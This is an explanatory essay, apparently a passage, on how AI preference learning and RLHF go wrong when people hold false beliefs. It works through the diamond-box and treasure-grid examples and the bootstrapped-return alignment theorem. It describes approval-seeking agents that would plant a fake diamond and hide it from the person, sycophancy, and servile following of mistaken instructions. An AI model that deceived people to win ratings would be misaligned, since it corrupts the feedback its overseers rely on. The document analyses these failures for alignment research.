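# Learning human preferences from people who are mistaken about the world

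## What it means to serve a person's mistaken belief

Preference learning is the area of AI research on systems that infer what people want from their choices, ratings and orders. Developers use it because a complete goal is very hard to write down. But people act on both their goals and their beliefs about how the world works, and a choice does not show how much each contributed. If one of the beliefs is false, an AI agent can match a person's choices closely and still do what would be best only in the world the person imagines.

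Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an essay on what goal to give a very powerful AI, described a simple case. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks a helper for box A, but the helper knows that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his decision, and uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred still wants box B. Fred wanted whichever box held the diamond, and he asked for box A only because he guessed that the diamond was there. He will predictably be sorry if he gets box A and content if he gets box B.

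### Putting numbers on the boxes

Yudkowsky gave no probabilities, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose the diamond is worth 100 to Fred and an empty box is worth 0. Fred is 90% sure the diamond is in box A. The agent has weighed Fred's opinion along with everything else it knows, and is 95% sure the diamond is in box B.

| | Expected reward, box A | Expected reward, box B | Advantage of A | Advantage of B |
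|---|---|---|---|---|
| By Fred's beliefs | 90 | 10 | 0 | −80 |
| By the agent's beliefs | 5 | 95 | −90 | 0 |

By the agent's reckoning, giving Fred what he asked for costs him 90.

A reward function assigns each state or action a number for how much the person values it in itself. In the table's example, Fred's reward function gives 100 to holding the diamond and 0 to everything else, including box A, which he cares about only as a container. The dynamics are the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next. Taking box A leads to holding the diamond with probability 0.9 in Fred's dynamics and 0.05 in the agent's. The diamond's location is strictly a fact about the present, not about how the world changes, but it can go into the dynamics because it determines what follows from picking up each box. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state. The agent has only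 one choice to make here, so its policy is either "hand over A" or "hand over B".

Value is the total reward expected from a state onward. The state in front of the boxes is worth 90 under Fred's dynamics and 95 under the agent's, if the best box is chosen. The advantage of an action is its expected total reward minus that of the best action available, so the best action scores zero and the others score below it. Box B is 80 worse than box A under Fred's dynamics, but box A is 90 worse than box B under the agent's.

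Write $r$ for the person's reward function, $\tilde P$ for the dynamics the person believes in and $P$ for the true ones, as Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, do. The two candidate actions are then

$$a_{\text{belief}} = \arg\max_a \, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde P}[\, r \mid a \,] \qquad\qquad a_{\text{fact}} = \arg\max_a \, \mathbb{E}_{P}[\, r \mid a \,]$$

The first is the action with the highest expected reward if the person is right about the world, and the second is the one with the highest expected reward in the world as it actually is. The reward function is the same in both, so Fred and an agent that hands him box B agree about what is good for Fred and disagree only about where a diamond is.

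In a task with several steps, the quantity to maximise is the immediate reward of an action plus the value of wherever it leads:

$$Q_P(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_P(s')$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is a possible next state, and $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that discounts later rewards. The value $V_P$ depends on the dynamics at every later step, so a false belief about what happens at the tenth step can lead to a bad choice at the first.

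An agent has only an estimate of $P$. If it puts the chance that the diamond is in box B at $q$, then handing over B instead of A gains Fred $100(2q-1)$ on average. The gain is 90 at 95% confidence but only 20 at 60%, and below 50% Fred's own choice is better on average. This section's claims about serving Fred badly assume that the agent has good grounds for its estimate.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes several things that an AI system might align with, and in Fred's case they don't all favour the same box. His instruction and his revealed preference, the one his behaviour shows, are both for box A. His expressed intention is harder to place, since he intends both to take box A and to have the diamond; Gabriel notes that intentions can be misinformed. Only Fred's informed preference, what he would want if he were rational and knew the facts,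 is clearly for box B. Gabriel also notes a drawback of aligning with informed preferences, which is that the agent has to apply a corrective filter to the preferences it observes and so can't go by observation alone. In Fred's case the filter is a claim about what he believes, which the agent needs some way to obtain.

### How agents learn preferences

Most preference learning uses one of two families of methods. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward function that a person's demonstrated behaviour maximises. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs or pick the better of two outputs (or of two short stretches of a robot's behaviour). Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each output a score. A larger gap between two scores means a higher predicted chance that a person picks the higher-scoring output. Developers adjust the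 scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, then train the agent to produce outputs that score well.

Both families assume that people roughly maximise a reward, an idea that Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, trace to rational choice theory. The usual way to make "roughly" precise is the Boltzmann rule, under which the probability of a choice $c$ is proportional to $\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)])$, where $U(c)$ is the utility of the choice and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Calculating the expectation requires somebody's probabilities. With $\beta$ set at 0.05, the rule predicts that Fred picks box A about 98% of the time if the probabilities are his own, but only about 1% of the time if the learner assumes that Fred knows what the learner knows. If Fred keeps picking box A, a learner that has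 fixed his beliefs in advance will most naturally revise the reward it attributes to him.

Adding noise to the model of the person does not solve this problem. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) points out that people depart from the best choice in systematic ways, including through persistent false beliefs, and that a learner which treats these departures as random error risks drawing wrong conclusions about their preferences. Fred makes the same error every time, so more data will not average it out as it would random errors, and will only make the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

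There is some direct evidence that people's recorded preferences partly reflect their beliefs. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) studies what people who judge an agent's behavior believe it can do. In a human study, giving people information beforehand changed these beliefs and also changed their preferences. In synthetic experiments, a mismatch between the agent's assumed and actual abilities led to worse policies. The work did not include running the full training process on human judgments, so the size of the harm in practice is unknown.

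One well-known proposal changes the agent's goal instead of its model of the person. In the game defined in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot's payoff is the human's reward, which the robot does not know at the start. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, for instance by asking questions. It also keeps the robot from adopting the human's wants as its own, so a robot that sees someone reach for coffee every morning should bring coffee, not want some. But both players observe the true state of the world at every step, and the human's only private information is the reward, so the game cannot represent Fred, who is wrong about the boxes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) raises this difficulty for similar games, because an AI system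 that forms its own beliefs and infers only the person's tastes may decide differently from the person even when their tastes agree.

### Three ways to end up handing over box A

An agent can learn Fred's reward exactly and still plan using his mistaken beliefs about the world. It aims to get him the diamond, takes his word for where it is, and fetches box A. Language models do something like this when they accept whatever a user says as true. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 390 constructed cases in which a user's request rests on a mistake, includes a home cook who tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water as if it were a stock cube and asks how to make it blend. Two models both worked toward a decent meal, but InternLM suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch, while GPT-5 questioned whether the paste should go into the pot at all and suggested another way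 to prepare it.

Ignorance only partly explains answers like InternLM's. Ruan and colleagues asked models for a solution in two ways, once directly and once with an instruction to first work out the user's beliefs and background and then use them. The second prompt raised GPT-5.6-Sol's solution scores by an average of 13 points, to about 37 out of 100, while a generic prompt to reason step by step left them at about 26. So the model could often identify the mistake when told to look for one, but made little use of that ability otherwise. Some of the gain may be an artefact of the scoring, because the instructions for writing the marking criteria required answers to explicitly refute any misconception, and a prompt about the user's beliefs encourages that.

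In another kind of failure the agent plans with the true dynamics, but the false belief has already got into the reward it learned. Marklund and Van Roy work through a case with a robot on a grid. The person wants the robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, close to the treasure. The person therefore prefers to see the robot go left. The learner knows that the grid does not wrap around and assumes that the person knows it too. From the person's choices it recovers how good each action looks to the person, and then it searches for a reward function $\tilde r$ that would make the actions look equally good in the real grid:

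$$\Delta_{*,\tilde P,\,r} = \Delta_{*,P,\,\tilde r}$$

The advantage of each action under the person's real goals and mistaken dynamics equals its advantage under the learned reward and the true dynamics. The best policy under the learned reward is therefore the one that would be best if the person were right about the dynamics. In the grid, the learned reward favors moving left from the leftmost cell, so the robot pushes against a wall.

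The same arithmetic works for the boxes. Fred behaves as if box A were 80 better than box B, but by the agent's probabilities it is 90 worse. To close the gap, the agent can conclude that Fred gets a bonus of 170 from box A itself, on top of the value of any diamond. It could equally well conclude that Fred dislikes diamonds, at about minus 89 apiece, and picks the box less likely to contain one. Both rewards predict Fred's choices exactly as well as the true explanation does, so a builder who checks only whether the agent predicts his next choice will find nothing wrong. Gabriel mentions the general problem, known as degeneracy, that any observed behaviour is optimal under many reward functions.

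An agent may also aim at Fred's approval. If Fred rates the agent's choice before the box is opened, he rates by his own beliefs, and the expected rating is 90 for box A and 10 for box B. Even an agent that knows exactly where the diamond is can expect a higher rating for box A. If Fred waited until he had opened the box, his rating would depend on whether the diamond was inside. RLHF often collects judgments at the earlier point, from people who read an answer and have no chance to act on it. According to *Epistemic Traps* (2026), human preference data often favours agreement and confident wording over correctness. In language models, this failure is called sycophancy.

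Letting Fred look inside the boxes helps show which failure an agent has, which matters to anyone who has to repair it. Fred now asks for box B. The agent that planned using his beliefs also chooses B once it adopts his corrected beliefs, and so does the agent that wants his approval. The agent that absorbed his mistaken belief into the reward still prefers box A, at 170 to 100, and treats Fred's new choice as an anomaly. Correcting Fred doesn't change this agent's preference until it learns a different reward.

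The other two differ in how they treat a glass replica. Suppose the agent could put one in box A, and Fred cannot tell glass from diamond. An agent that wants approval values the replica as much as a real diamond, and it has a reason to keep Fred from finding out. An agent with the right reward gains nothing from the replica, even when it plans with Fred's beliefs, because Fred believes a real diamond is already in the box. Pursuing approval is therefore the more worrying failure in a capable agent, because the agent uses its greater skill to manage what the person believes.

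### Four responses, and the servile one

Suppose the agent has the right reward, plans with the facts and has noticed Fred's mistake. It can obey and hand over box A, or act on the facts and hand over box B. It can also tell Fred that the diamond is in box B and let him choose again, or ask him something, such as whether he wants box A or the diamond. Yudkowsky's list of ways to help includes most of these and some stranger ones. One is to quietly move the diamond into box A, which carries out the order to the letter and gets Fred his diamond by making his belief true. Another is to let Fred make his own mistake so that he chooses boxes more carefully in future, which looks the same as obeying from the outside but is done for Fred's good.

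*BASIS* gives a more ordinary example of someone in Fred's position. A programmer sees an error message reporting a missing module, concludes that the package isn't installed, and asks a coding agent to reinstall it. The package is installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, which has its own set of packages, so reinstalling changes nothing. An agent that acts on the facts switches to the right environment. It could also explain the cause and let the programmer make the switch, or ask which environment the program is supposed to use.

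Ruan and colleagues also looked at how agents handle such cases in real use. Annotators read 100 recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents and judged that 47 had begun with a flawed instruction: 24 incomplete, 14 incorrect and 9 both. Following the instruction literally would not have finished the job in any of the 47, but the agents did so in 22. In 16 they asked for clarification but stayed within the user's mistaken framing, and in only 9 did they recognise the gap and act on it. The 47% is not an estimate for requests in general, because the sample included only sessions of more than eight turns, and trouble makes sessions longer. About half of the flawed instructions only left something out, which is a milder problem than Fred's. Still, the 16 sessions illustrate that a clarifying question may not help if it accepts the user's mistake, as when an agent asks Fred whether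 he would like box A now or after lunch.

Everyday tasks seem to discourage AI systems from telling people they are mistaken. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) gives language models tasks that contain a false statement, such as an instruction to discuss the controversy when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2019, four years before its actual release. It finds that routine task requests suppress factual correction. Silence can also be reasonable. In *MindHelper* (2026), which tests household robots, the robot is supposed to say nothing about a harmless false belief. It brings a man called David an apple from the refrigerator only when he cannot find it because he is wrong about where it is.

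Servile behaviour is following what a person says, expects or believes when the agent has good reason to think that doing so serves the person's own goals less well. Obedience alone is not servile. An agent is not servile if it hands over box A because it is only 55% sure of box B, or because Fred has said he wants to learn from his errors. An agent can also combine responses without being servile. In *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith distinguish a user's immediate desires from the final goals behind them, and say that helpfulness does not mean "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". But they also say that if a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude should voice its concerns and then attempt the fix as asked. By then the user has heard the objection, so their choice no longer depends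 on Claude withholding it.

The phrase "the person's own goals" is easy to apply to Fred, who doesn't care about boxes. It is harder to apply to the smoker in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), who values smoking only because of a false belief that it has negligible effects on health. The smoker may well enjoy the cigarette for its own sake, so a reward function has to include both pleasure and health. The false belief is only about how likely smoking is to damage health. Given the true risk, the smoker's own weighting of pleasure and health would favor not smoking. An agent that fetches the cigarettes without mentioning the risk is therefore servile in the sense defined here. Whether it should refuse to fetch them is a separate question, because refusing would take the decision away from the smoker, while mentioning lung disease would not.

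## Choosing a model of how beliefs shape a person's choices

Before collecting any data, an agent's builder picks a formula that links a person's choices to the person's reward function. The formula partly determines whether the agent learns that Fred wants the diamond or that he wants box A. The formulas in use differ in the role they give to the person's beliefs.

The choices here are between partial trajectories, short stretches of behaviour such as two clips of a robot. A partial trajectory $h$ starts in state $s_0$, runs through a series of actions and states, and stops in state $s_T$ after $T$ steps. Each clip gets a score, and the gap between two scores sets the probability of each choice:

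$$\Pr(h \text{ over } h') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}(h)-\text{score}(h'))}}$$

When two clips have equal scores, the person is equally likely to choose either one. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring clip a 73% chance of being chosen, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. The model's builder decides what goes into the score.

### Three scores

The simplest score is the partial return, which is the reward collected during the clip:

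$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) popularised a model in which a person compares clips of an agent's behaviour by adding up the reward for what each clip shows. In this model, the person ignores what would happen after a clip ends, so their beliefs about the world have no influence on the choice. Christiano and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robot movement with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions, and taught some new behaviours with about an hour of human time. Most later work on RLHF kept the same model.

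That is hard to believe of real people. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, imagine one clip in which a car speeds toward a brick wall and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip stops before the impact. The scrape has a cost and the coming crash has none yet, so partial return favours the car that is about to crash. Their alternative adds up the advantages of the actions in the clip:

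$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \Delta_*(s_t,a_t), \qquad \Delta_*(s,a)=Q_*(s,a)-V_*(s)$$

Knox and colleagues use the negative of this sum and call it regret. A person who chooses by cumulative advantage is judging decisions. The best available action scores zero whatever its outcome, and buying a lottery ticket counts as a poor decision even in a clip where the ticket wins. To judge this way, the person has to know which action was best, which requires correct beliefs about the dynamics. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that people will be worse at recognising good and bad behaviour where they have less expertise.

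Marklund and Van Roy propose the bootstrapped return, which keeps the collected reward and adds the value that the person expects from the place where the clip stops:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

Here $V$ is the person's own estimate, and nothing in the formula requires it to be right.

### The treasure grid in numbers

In Marklund and Van Roy's treasure grid, path A leads to the left edge and has a penalty of 1, while path B has a penalty of 2. The other numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the grid is a row of seven cells. The robot starts in cell 2, a treasure worth 10 is in cell 7, and each step has a penalty of 1.

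Path A takes one step left and ends in cell 1. Someone who thinks the row wraps around believes the treasure is one more step to the left, so they value cell 1 at 9. Someone who knows there is a wall counts six steps back to the treasure, so they value cell 1 at 4. Path B takes two steps right and ends in cell 4, three steps from the treasure, which both people value at 7.

| | A, person expects wrapping | B, person expects wrapping | A, person expects a wall | B, person expects a wall |
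|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Value of the end cell | 9 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Bootstrapped return | 8 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Cumulative advantage | 0 | −3 | −2 | 0 |

Under partial return, both people pick A 73% of the time, including the one who thinks A leads away from the treasure. Under either of the other scores, the person who expects wrapping picks A 95% of the time and the person who expects a wall picks it 12% of the time.

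Cumulative advantage and bootstrapped return give the same gap between A and B here, because both paths start in the same cell and neither clip shows anything that would surprise the person. The two scores give different gaps when a clip contradicts the person's belief. Suppose the robot in cell 1 presses left, bumps into the wall and stays where it is. For the person who expects wrapping, pressing left was the best decision, so its advantage is 0, compared with −2 for stepping right. The bootstrapped return is −1 + 9 = 8 for the bump and −1 + 8 = 7 for stepping right. The gap is therefore 2 with advantage but only 1 with bootstrapped return, because the bootstrapped return uses the cell where the robot ended up and the advantage uses the one where the person expected it to go.

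### How a false belief turns into a false goal

The learner that pushes its robot against the wall fits cumulative advantage. It looks for a reward whose advantages under the true dynamics $P$ match the person's advantages under the false dynamics $\tilde P$. The same action then has the highest advantage under both dynamics, so the agent repeats the person's mistake.

The person's advantages can serve as such a reward. No advantage is above 0, so if the advantages are the rewards, the most an agent can collect from any state is 0, and each action's advantage equals its reward.

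In the row of seven cells, the learned reward is 0 for moving left in cells 1, 2 and 3, and negative for moving right. From cell 4 onward, moving right gets the 0 instead. A robot that starts in cell 2 therefore walks to the left edge and presses against the wall forever. Each of these moves gets 0 under the learned reward but -1 under the person's real reward. A robot that starts in cell 5 goes straight to the treasure, so a builder who tests only on the right-hand side will find nothing wrong.

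When the person's beliefs are correct, learning from advantages does no such damage. An advantage is the reward of a step plus the change in value the person expects from it. Added up over a future (with discounting), the intermediate values cancel and only the starting value is left over:

$$V_{\pi,P,\Delta}(s) = V_{\pi,P,r}(s) - V_{\bar\pi,P,r}(s)$$

The left side is the value of a policy $\pi$ when the advantages $\Delta$ serve as the reward. The last term depends on the policy $\bar\pi$ that the person used to calculate the advantages, not on $\pi$, so advantages and true rewards rank all policies in the same order. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies this substitution of advantages for rewards, which happens when people choose by regret and the learner fits a partial-return model.

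The cancellation works only if each step starts with the value the person expected the previous step to lead to. It fails at the wall because the person credits pressing left with reaching the treasure, worth 10, but the robot is still in cell 1 and can collect the same credit again on its next step. An agent that knew the dynamics the person believes in could calculate the advantages correctly, but it would have to infer those dynamics first.

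### The Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove from two axioms that the bootstrapped return requires no knowledge of the person's dynamics. Their proof concerns two preference relations. The first, $\succeq$, ranks lotteries, which are probability distributions over endless trajectories. An agent should serve these preferences, but no one can show a person an endless trajectory. The second, $\succeq_\partial$, ranks partial trajectories, which people can compare.

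*Axiom 1* is that some reward function $r$ expresses the preferences between lotteries. A person weakly prefers lottery $\ell$ to $\ell'$ exactly when its expected total reward is at least as high as the discount factor approaches 1:

$$\ell \succeq \ell' \iff \lim_{\gamma \uparrow 1}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\ell}\big[\textstyle\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\ell'}\big[\textstyle\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\big]\Big)\ge 0$$

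*Axiom 2* connects the two relations. There is some policy $\tilde\pi$ and some dynamics $\tilde P$ such that, for all partial trajectories,

$$h \succeq_\partial h' \iff \Pr\nolimits_{\tilde\pi,\tilde P}(\cdot \mid h) \succeq \Pr\nolimits_{\tilde\pi,\tilde P}(\cdot \mid h')$$

In this model, the person imagines how each clip would continue and prefers the clip with the better imagined future. The person can be wrong about the world or about what the agent would do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* examines the second kind of belief.

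The theorem has two parts. First, some pair $(r,V)$ expresses the person's preferences between clips. If $B_{r,V}(h)$ is the bootstrapped return of clip $h$ under that pair, this means that

$$h \succeq_\partial h' \iff B_{r,V}(h) \ge B_{r,V}(h')$$

Second, in any pair $(r,V)$ that does this, $r$ also expresses the person's preferences between lotteries. So a learner that finds any perfect fit has found the person's goals.

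For the first part, the proof splits the imagined future at the point where the clip ends. The clip shows the reward before that point, and $V$ accounts for the reward after it. Total reward over an endless future can be infinite, so the proof measures every reward relative to $\bar r$, the average reward the person expects in the long run.

The second part relies on clips that stop in the same state. Both clips have the same $V(s_T)$, so it cancels and the choice depends only on $r$. The learner can find where a step's reward lies between the best and worst steps' rewards by comparing a long clip that repeats that step with a long clip that mixes the best and worst steps in some proportion. Enough such comparisons determine every reward up to a common scale and a common constant. The person's beliefs affect only the constant, through $\bar r$, and adding the same amount to every step's reward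 in an endless future doesn't change which future is better.

The value term can absorb a false belief because the learner fits it separately from the reward. A learner that fits advantages derives the values from its guess at the reward and its own dynamics. If the person's values differ from these, the learner can only adjust the reward. With the bootstrapped return, the learner uses no dynamics until it starts planning. The 9 that the mistaken person assigns to cell 1 stays in $V$. The agent then plans without $V$, using $r$ and the true dynamics, and goes right.

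The unknown constant is harmless only if the task never ends. Knox and colleagues give the example of a robot that loses 1 per step until it reaches a goal. If adding a constant turns that loss into a gain of 1, the robot does best by avoiding the goal. If a task can end early, the builder needs to fix the constant another way or make every run equally long.

Axiom 2 also requires that the person expects the effects of a clip to wear off, so that in the long run the robot spends the same share of its time in each state wherever it started. Someone who thinks the robot could fall down a shaft and never get out doesn't meet this condition. The proof then no longer guarantees that the offset is the same in every state, and the learned reward can partly reflect this belief.

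The clips also have to show outcomes. If every clip Fred sees ends with a closed box in his hands, the learner can observe only the sum of the reward for taking box A and the value of holding it, and cannot separate the two. It would help to have Fred compare a clip in which box A turns out to be empty with one in which box B turns out to hold the diamond. Fred picks the second, which rules out the theory that he gets a bonus of 170 from box A itself. Marklund and Van Roy consider this the main advantage of their setting over inverse reinforcement learning, where the learner sees what people do but not whether they are pleased with the result.

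This limits what the formula can do for language models. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) notes that most RLHF for language models treats an answer as a single step, and that the different preference models largely coincide in that case. A value term becomes useful when people judge longer interactions that include some of the consequences.

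### Two simulated people with the same goal

Marklund and Van Roy tried the method on a 5-by-5 grid with two simulated people. Both want the robot to go to the top right corner and stay there, so their reward is 1 in that corner and 0 elsewhere. Both expect the robot to make progress toward the corner 90% of the time and to stay put otherwise. One knows the walls are solid. The other thinks the robot can go through a wall and come out on the opposite side. That would put every corner close to the goal, so this person gives the corners high values.

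The clips were random walks of length 3 from random cells. The simulated people chose between them by bootstrapped return, with the random variation described above. The learner had to estimate a reward and a value for each of the 25 cells. To make this harder, the researchers removed clips that ended in the same cell. The learner needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error in the reward down to 0.1, on a scale from 0 (the lowest reward) to 1 (the highest). It recovered the same reward from both people, although they had made different choices.

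That is a lot of data for a tiny world, about 300 comparisons for each number the learner had to estimate. Knox and colleagues, who collected real people's preferences on a 10-by-10 grid, ended up with 1,812 comparisons in total. A neural network that shares information between similar states might need fewer comparisons per state, but the learner used a separate number for every cell, so the experiment did not test this.

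Learning became much slower when the researchers multiplied the first person's values by 2, 4 or 8, probably because large values make choices too predictable. If the end states differ in value by 8, the person picks the better one 99.97% of the time, and a small reward along the way hardly changes that.

Comparing clips that end in the same state avoids the problem, because $V(s_T)$ cancels out regardless of what the person believes. In the row of seven cells, walking directly from cell 2 to cell 4 incurs a penalty of 2, and stepping back to cell 1 first raises the penalty to 4. The person who expects wrapping and the person who expects a wall both prefer the direct walk by the same margin. In the 5-by-5 grid, giving all clips the same end cell sped up learning, especially when the values were large.

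For such pairs, partial return is the right formula, so a builder who can choose the clips may not need a value term. Finding such pairs is easiest in a small simulated world. In chess or in video from a robot's camera, two clips rarely end in exactly the same state unless someone arranges it.

### When people choose by a different formula

The simulated people made choices using exactly the formula that the learner fitted, but real people may not. Marklund and Van Roy therefore worked out what each learner would conclude from unlimited data if the person used one of the other formulas. In the two rows on cumulative advantage, the agent knows the true dynamics.

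| How the person chooses | Agent fits partial return | Agent fits cumulative advantage | Agent fits bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | aligned | not aligned | aligned |
| Cumulative advantage, true beliefs | aligned | aligned | aligned |
| Cumulative advantage, false beliefs | not aligned | not aligned | not aligned |
| Bootstrapped return | not aligned | not aligned | aligned |

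"Not aligned" means that the learner can end up with the wrong goals, not that it always will. The bootstrapped return does at least as well as the others in every row. It can also describe people who choose by partial return, because it becomes the partial return when $V$ is set to zero everywhere.

Fitting cumulative advantage to such people can go badly wrong. For example, a world might have a good state and a bad state, with each action either staying or moving to the other state. Staying in the good state gives a reward of $-\epsilon$, for some tiny $\epsilon > 0$, and leaving it gives 0. Every step in the bad state gives $-1$. A person who considers only immediate rewards will slightly favour leaving the good state. The learner interprets this preference as a judgment that leaving is better in the long run, so the agent moves to the bad state.

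Partial return fails with people who look ahead, even if all their beliefs are correct. Suppose action $a$ earns 0 and leads to a state worth 1, while $a'$ earns 0.5 and leads to a state worth −1. The person scores the clips at 1 and −0.5 and picks the clip of $a$ about 82% of the time. If this pair comes up often enough, the learner wrongly concludes that $a$ has the higher reward. A different selection of clips would have led it to infer a different reward. In the extreme case where every clip shows one step from the same state, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves that the learner recovers the person's value function instead of the reward, an error that can do severe damage.

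No model works for a person who judges decisions by false beliefs. Such a person scores a clip by adding up advantages. That score is exactly the bootstrapped return of someone who finds those advantages rewarding in themselves and expects nothing further from the end state. This second description fits the data perfectly, so the learner leaves $V$ at zero and puts the false belief into the reward. A clip of the robot bumping into the wall does not help, because the person still gives pressing left the highest possible score. Cumulative advantage ignores luck, which is a strength when the person understands the odds, but when the person is mistaken, it also ignores the evidence of the mistake.

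There is a version of regret that does take outcomes into account. Knox and colleagues define it for worlds without chance, as the value of the starting state minus the bootstrapped return:

$$V_*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)+V_*(s_T)\Big)$$

Marklund and Van Roy suggest that adding a separate term for the starting state to their formula would cover people who choose this way. If so, the hopeless case is narrower than it appears in the table, and applies only to people who judge an action by what they thought it would do, regardless of what it did.

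### What is known about real people

The best evidence on how people choose comes from Knox and colleagues, who collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Participants compared clips of a van crossing a grid with coins, roadblocks and sheep to deliver a package. Regret predicted their choices better than partial return, with a loss of 0.57 against 0.62 (lower is better, and guessing gives 0.69). Among pairs of clips with the same difference in collected reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more, so they were considering what could happen after the clip ended.

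These data provide little evidence about false beliefs, because the researchers taught participants the rules of the grid and removed people who did badly on a comprehension test. Nothing in the task happened by chance, so regret was also the same as the version that counts outcomes. The results are a good reason to doubt partial return, but they do not show whether a mistaken person judges decisions or outcomes.

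Knox and colleagues suspect that people can do either, depending on their training and how the question is asked. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later tried to steer people toward particular formulas on a similar grid. Showing people the regret or partial return of each clip moved their choices toward that formula, and so did teaching them to calculate it. The people who learned regret were taught the outcome-counting version, reward plus change in value, which is close to the bootstrapped return. The effect of that training did not carry over to a new grid with different rewards, possibly because participants were tired. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker and less consistent effects. The researchers left the bootstrapped return itself to future work.

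A close relative of the bootstrapped return appears in Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, a method that trains an agent directly on comparisons of clips without first learning a reward. They object that regret requires people to know the best policy. In their model, people only have to guess how the behaviour they are watching will continue, and each guess can be off by up to $\nu$. With clips of length $L$ and $N$ steps of footage in total, the error in estimating how good a policy is stays, with probability $1-\delta$, below

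$$\gamma^{L-1}\nu+\frac{\sqrt{L\log(2/\delta)/N}}{1-\gamma}$$

The first term is the person's misjudgment of the future. Longer clips shrink this term because the person's guess about the future starts later and is discounted more. But they also leave fewer clips to average over, which raises the second term. In a simulated running task, the best clip length grew with the amount of footage, as the formula predicts.

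The protection against false beliefs is modest. With a discount factor of 0.99 and clips of 50 steps, 61% of the person's error remains. Assmus and colleagues also do not try to separate reward from value, so the remaining error goes into training. In the robot tasks, their simulated evaluators based the expected future on what actually happened later in the same run, so none held a systematically false belief.

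The learner can also be wrong about the world. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses how errors in the learner's model of the dynamics distort the reward it infers, in addition to the error from limited data. This is a further reason to prefer a formula that interprets choices without using this model, although the learner still needs a good model of the dynamics when it plans.

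Marklund and Van Roy mention two simplifications in their model of the person. The reward depends on a state the person can observe, which they call a strong assumption, and the person's beliefs stay fixed. Someone who has just watched the robot bump into the wall would probably stop valuing cell 1 at 9, but the simulated person in the 5-by-5 grid keeps believing in wrapping however many such clips they see. Marklund and Van Roy suggest modelling people as uncertain about the dynamics, so that each clip can change what they expect from the next.

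## Checking whether the learned reward confuses means with ends

A learned reward function should contain only the person's terminal goals, the things they want for their own sake, and whoever builds the agent has to check that it does. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. If Alice prefers the taste of vegetables, eating them is a terminal goal. But if she dislikes vegetables and eats them only because she thinks they are healthy, eating them is an instrumental goal, a means to her terminal goal of health. A helpful assistant would then look for a healthier ice cream, while one that mistook eating vegetables for her terminal goal would cook more of them.

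A false belief about means does lasting harm once an agent rewards the means as an end. This happened with the agent that still preferred box A after Fred had seen where the diamond was. Similarly, if Alice drinks celery juice only because she wrongly believes it lowers her blood pressure, an assistant that rewards the juice itself may keep serving it long after she stops believing it helps.

### Mixing reward with value

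Marklund and colleagues study tasks that never end, and they judge a policy by its average reward per step. They write $r_*$ for the best achievable average and $V_*(s)$ for the total reward above that average that the best policy can expect from state $s$ onward. A proxy $\hat r$ is a reward function that stands in for the true one, whether a developer wrote it or an agent learned it. The proxy conflates reward and value if

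$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

for some $c > 0$, some constant $k$ and some $\beta$ above 0 and no greater than 1. They call $\beta$ the degree of conflation. The constants $c$ and $k$ are there because rescaling all rewards, or adding the same amount to each, does not change which policy is better. When $\beta$ is close to 0 the proxy is nearly the true reward. When it is 1 the proxy is pure value, and the agent earns reward just for being somewhere promising.

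Developers often reward intermediate steps on purpose, a practice known as reward shaping, because an agent learns faster from frequent small rewards than from a rare large one. A learned reward that slightly confuses means with ends might therefore seem harmless or even useful, but Marklund and colleagues constructed a small example in which an agent with such a reward falls far short of doing the task the way a person would.

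### Three states

The example has a common state with reward 0, an instrumental goal with reward −1 and a terminal goal with reward $M$. The agent can move or stay. Moving from the common state reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Moving from the instrumental goal always leads to the terminal goal, and from there the agent always returns to the common state.

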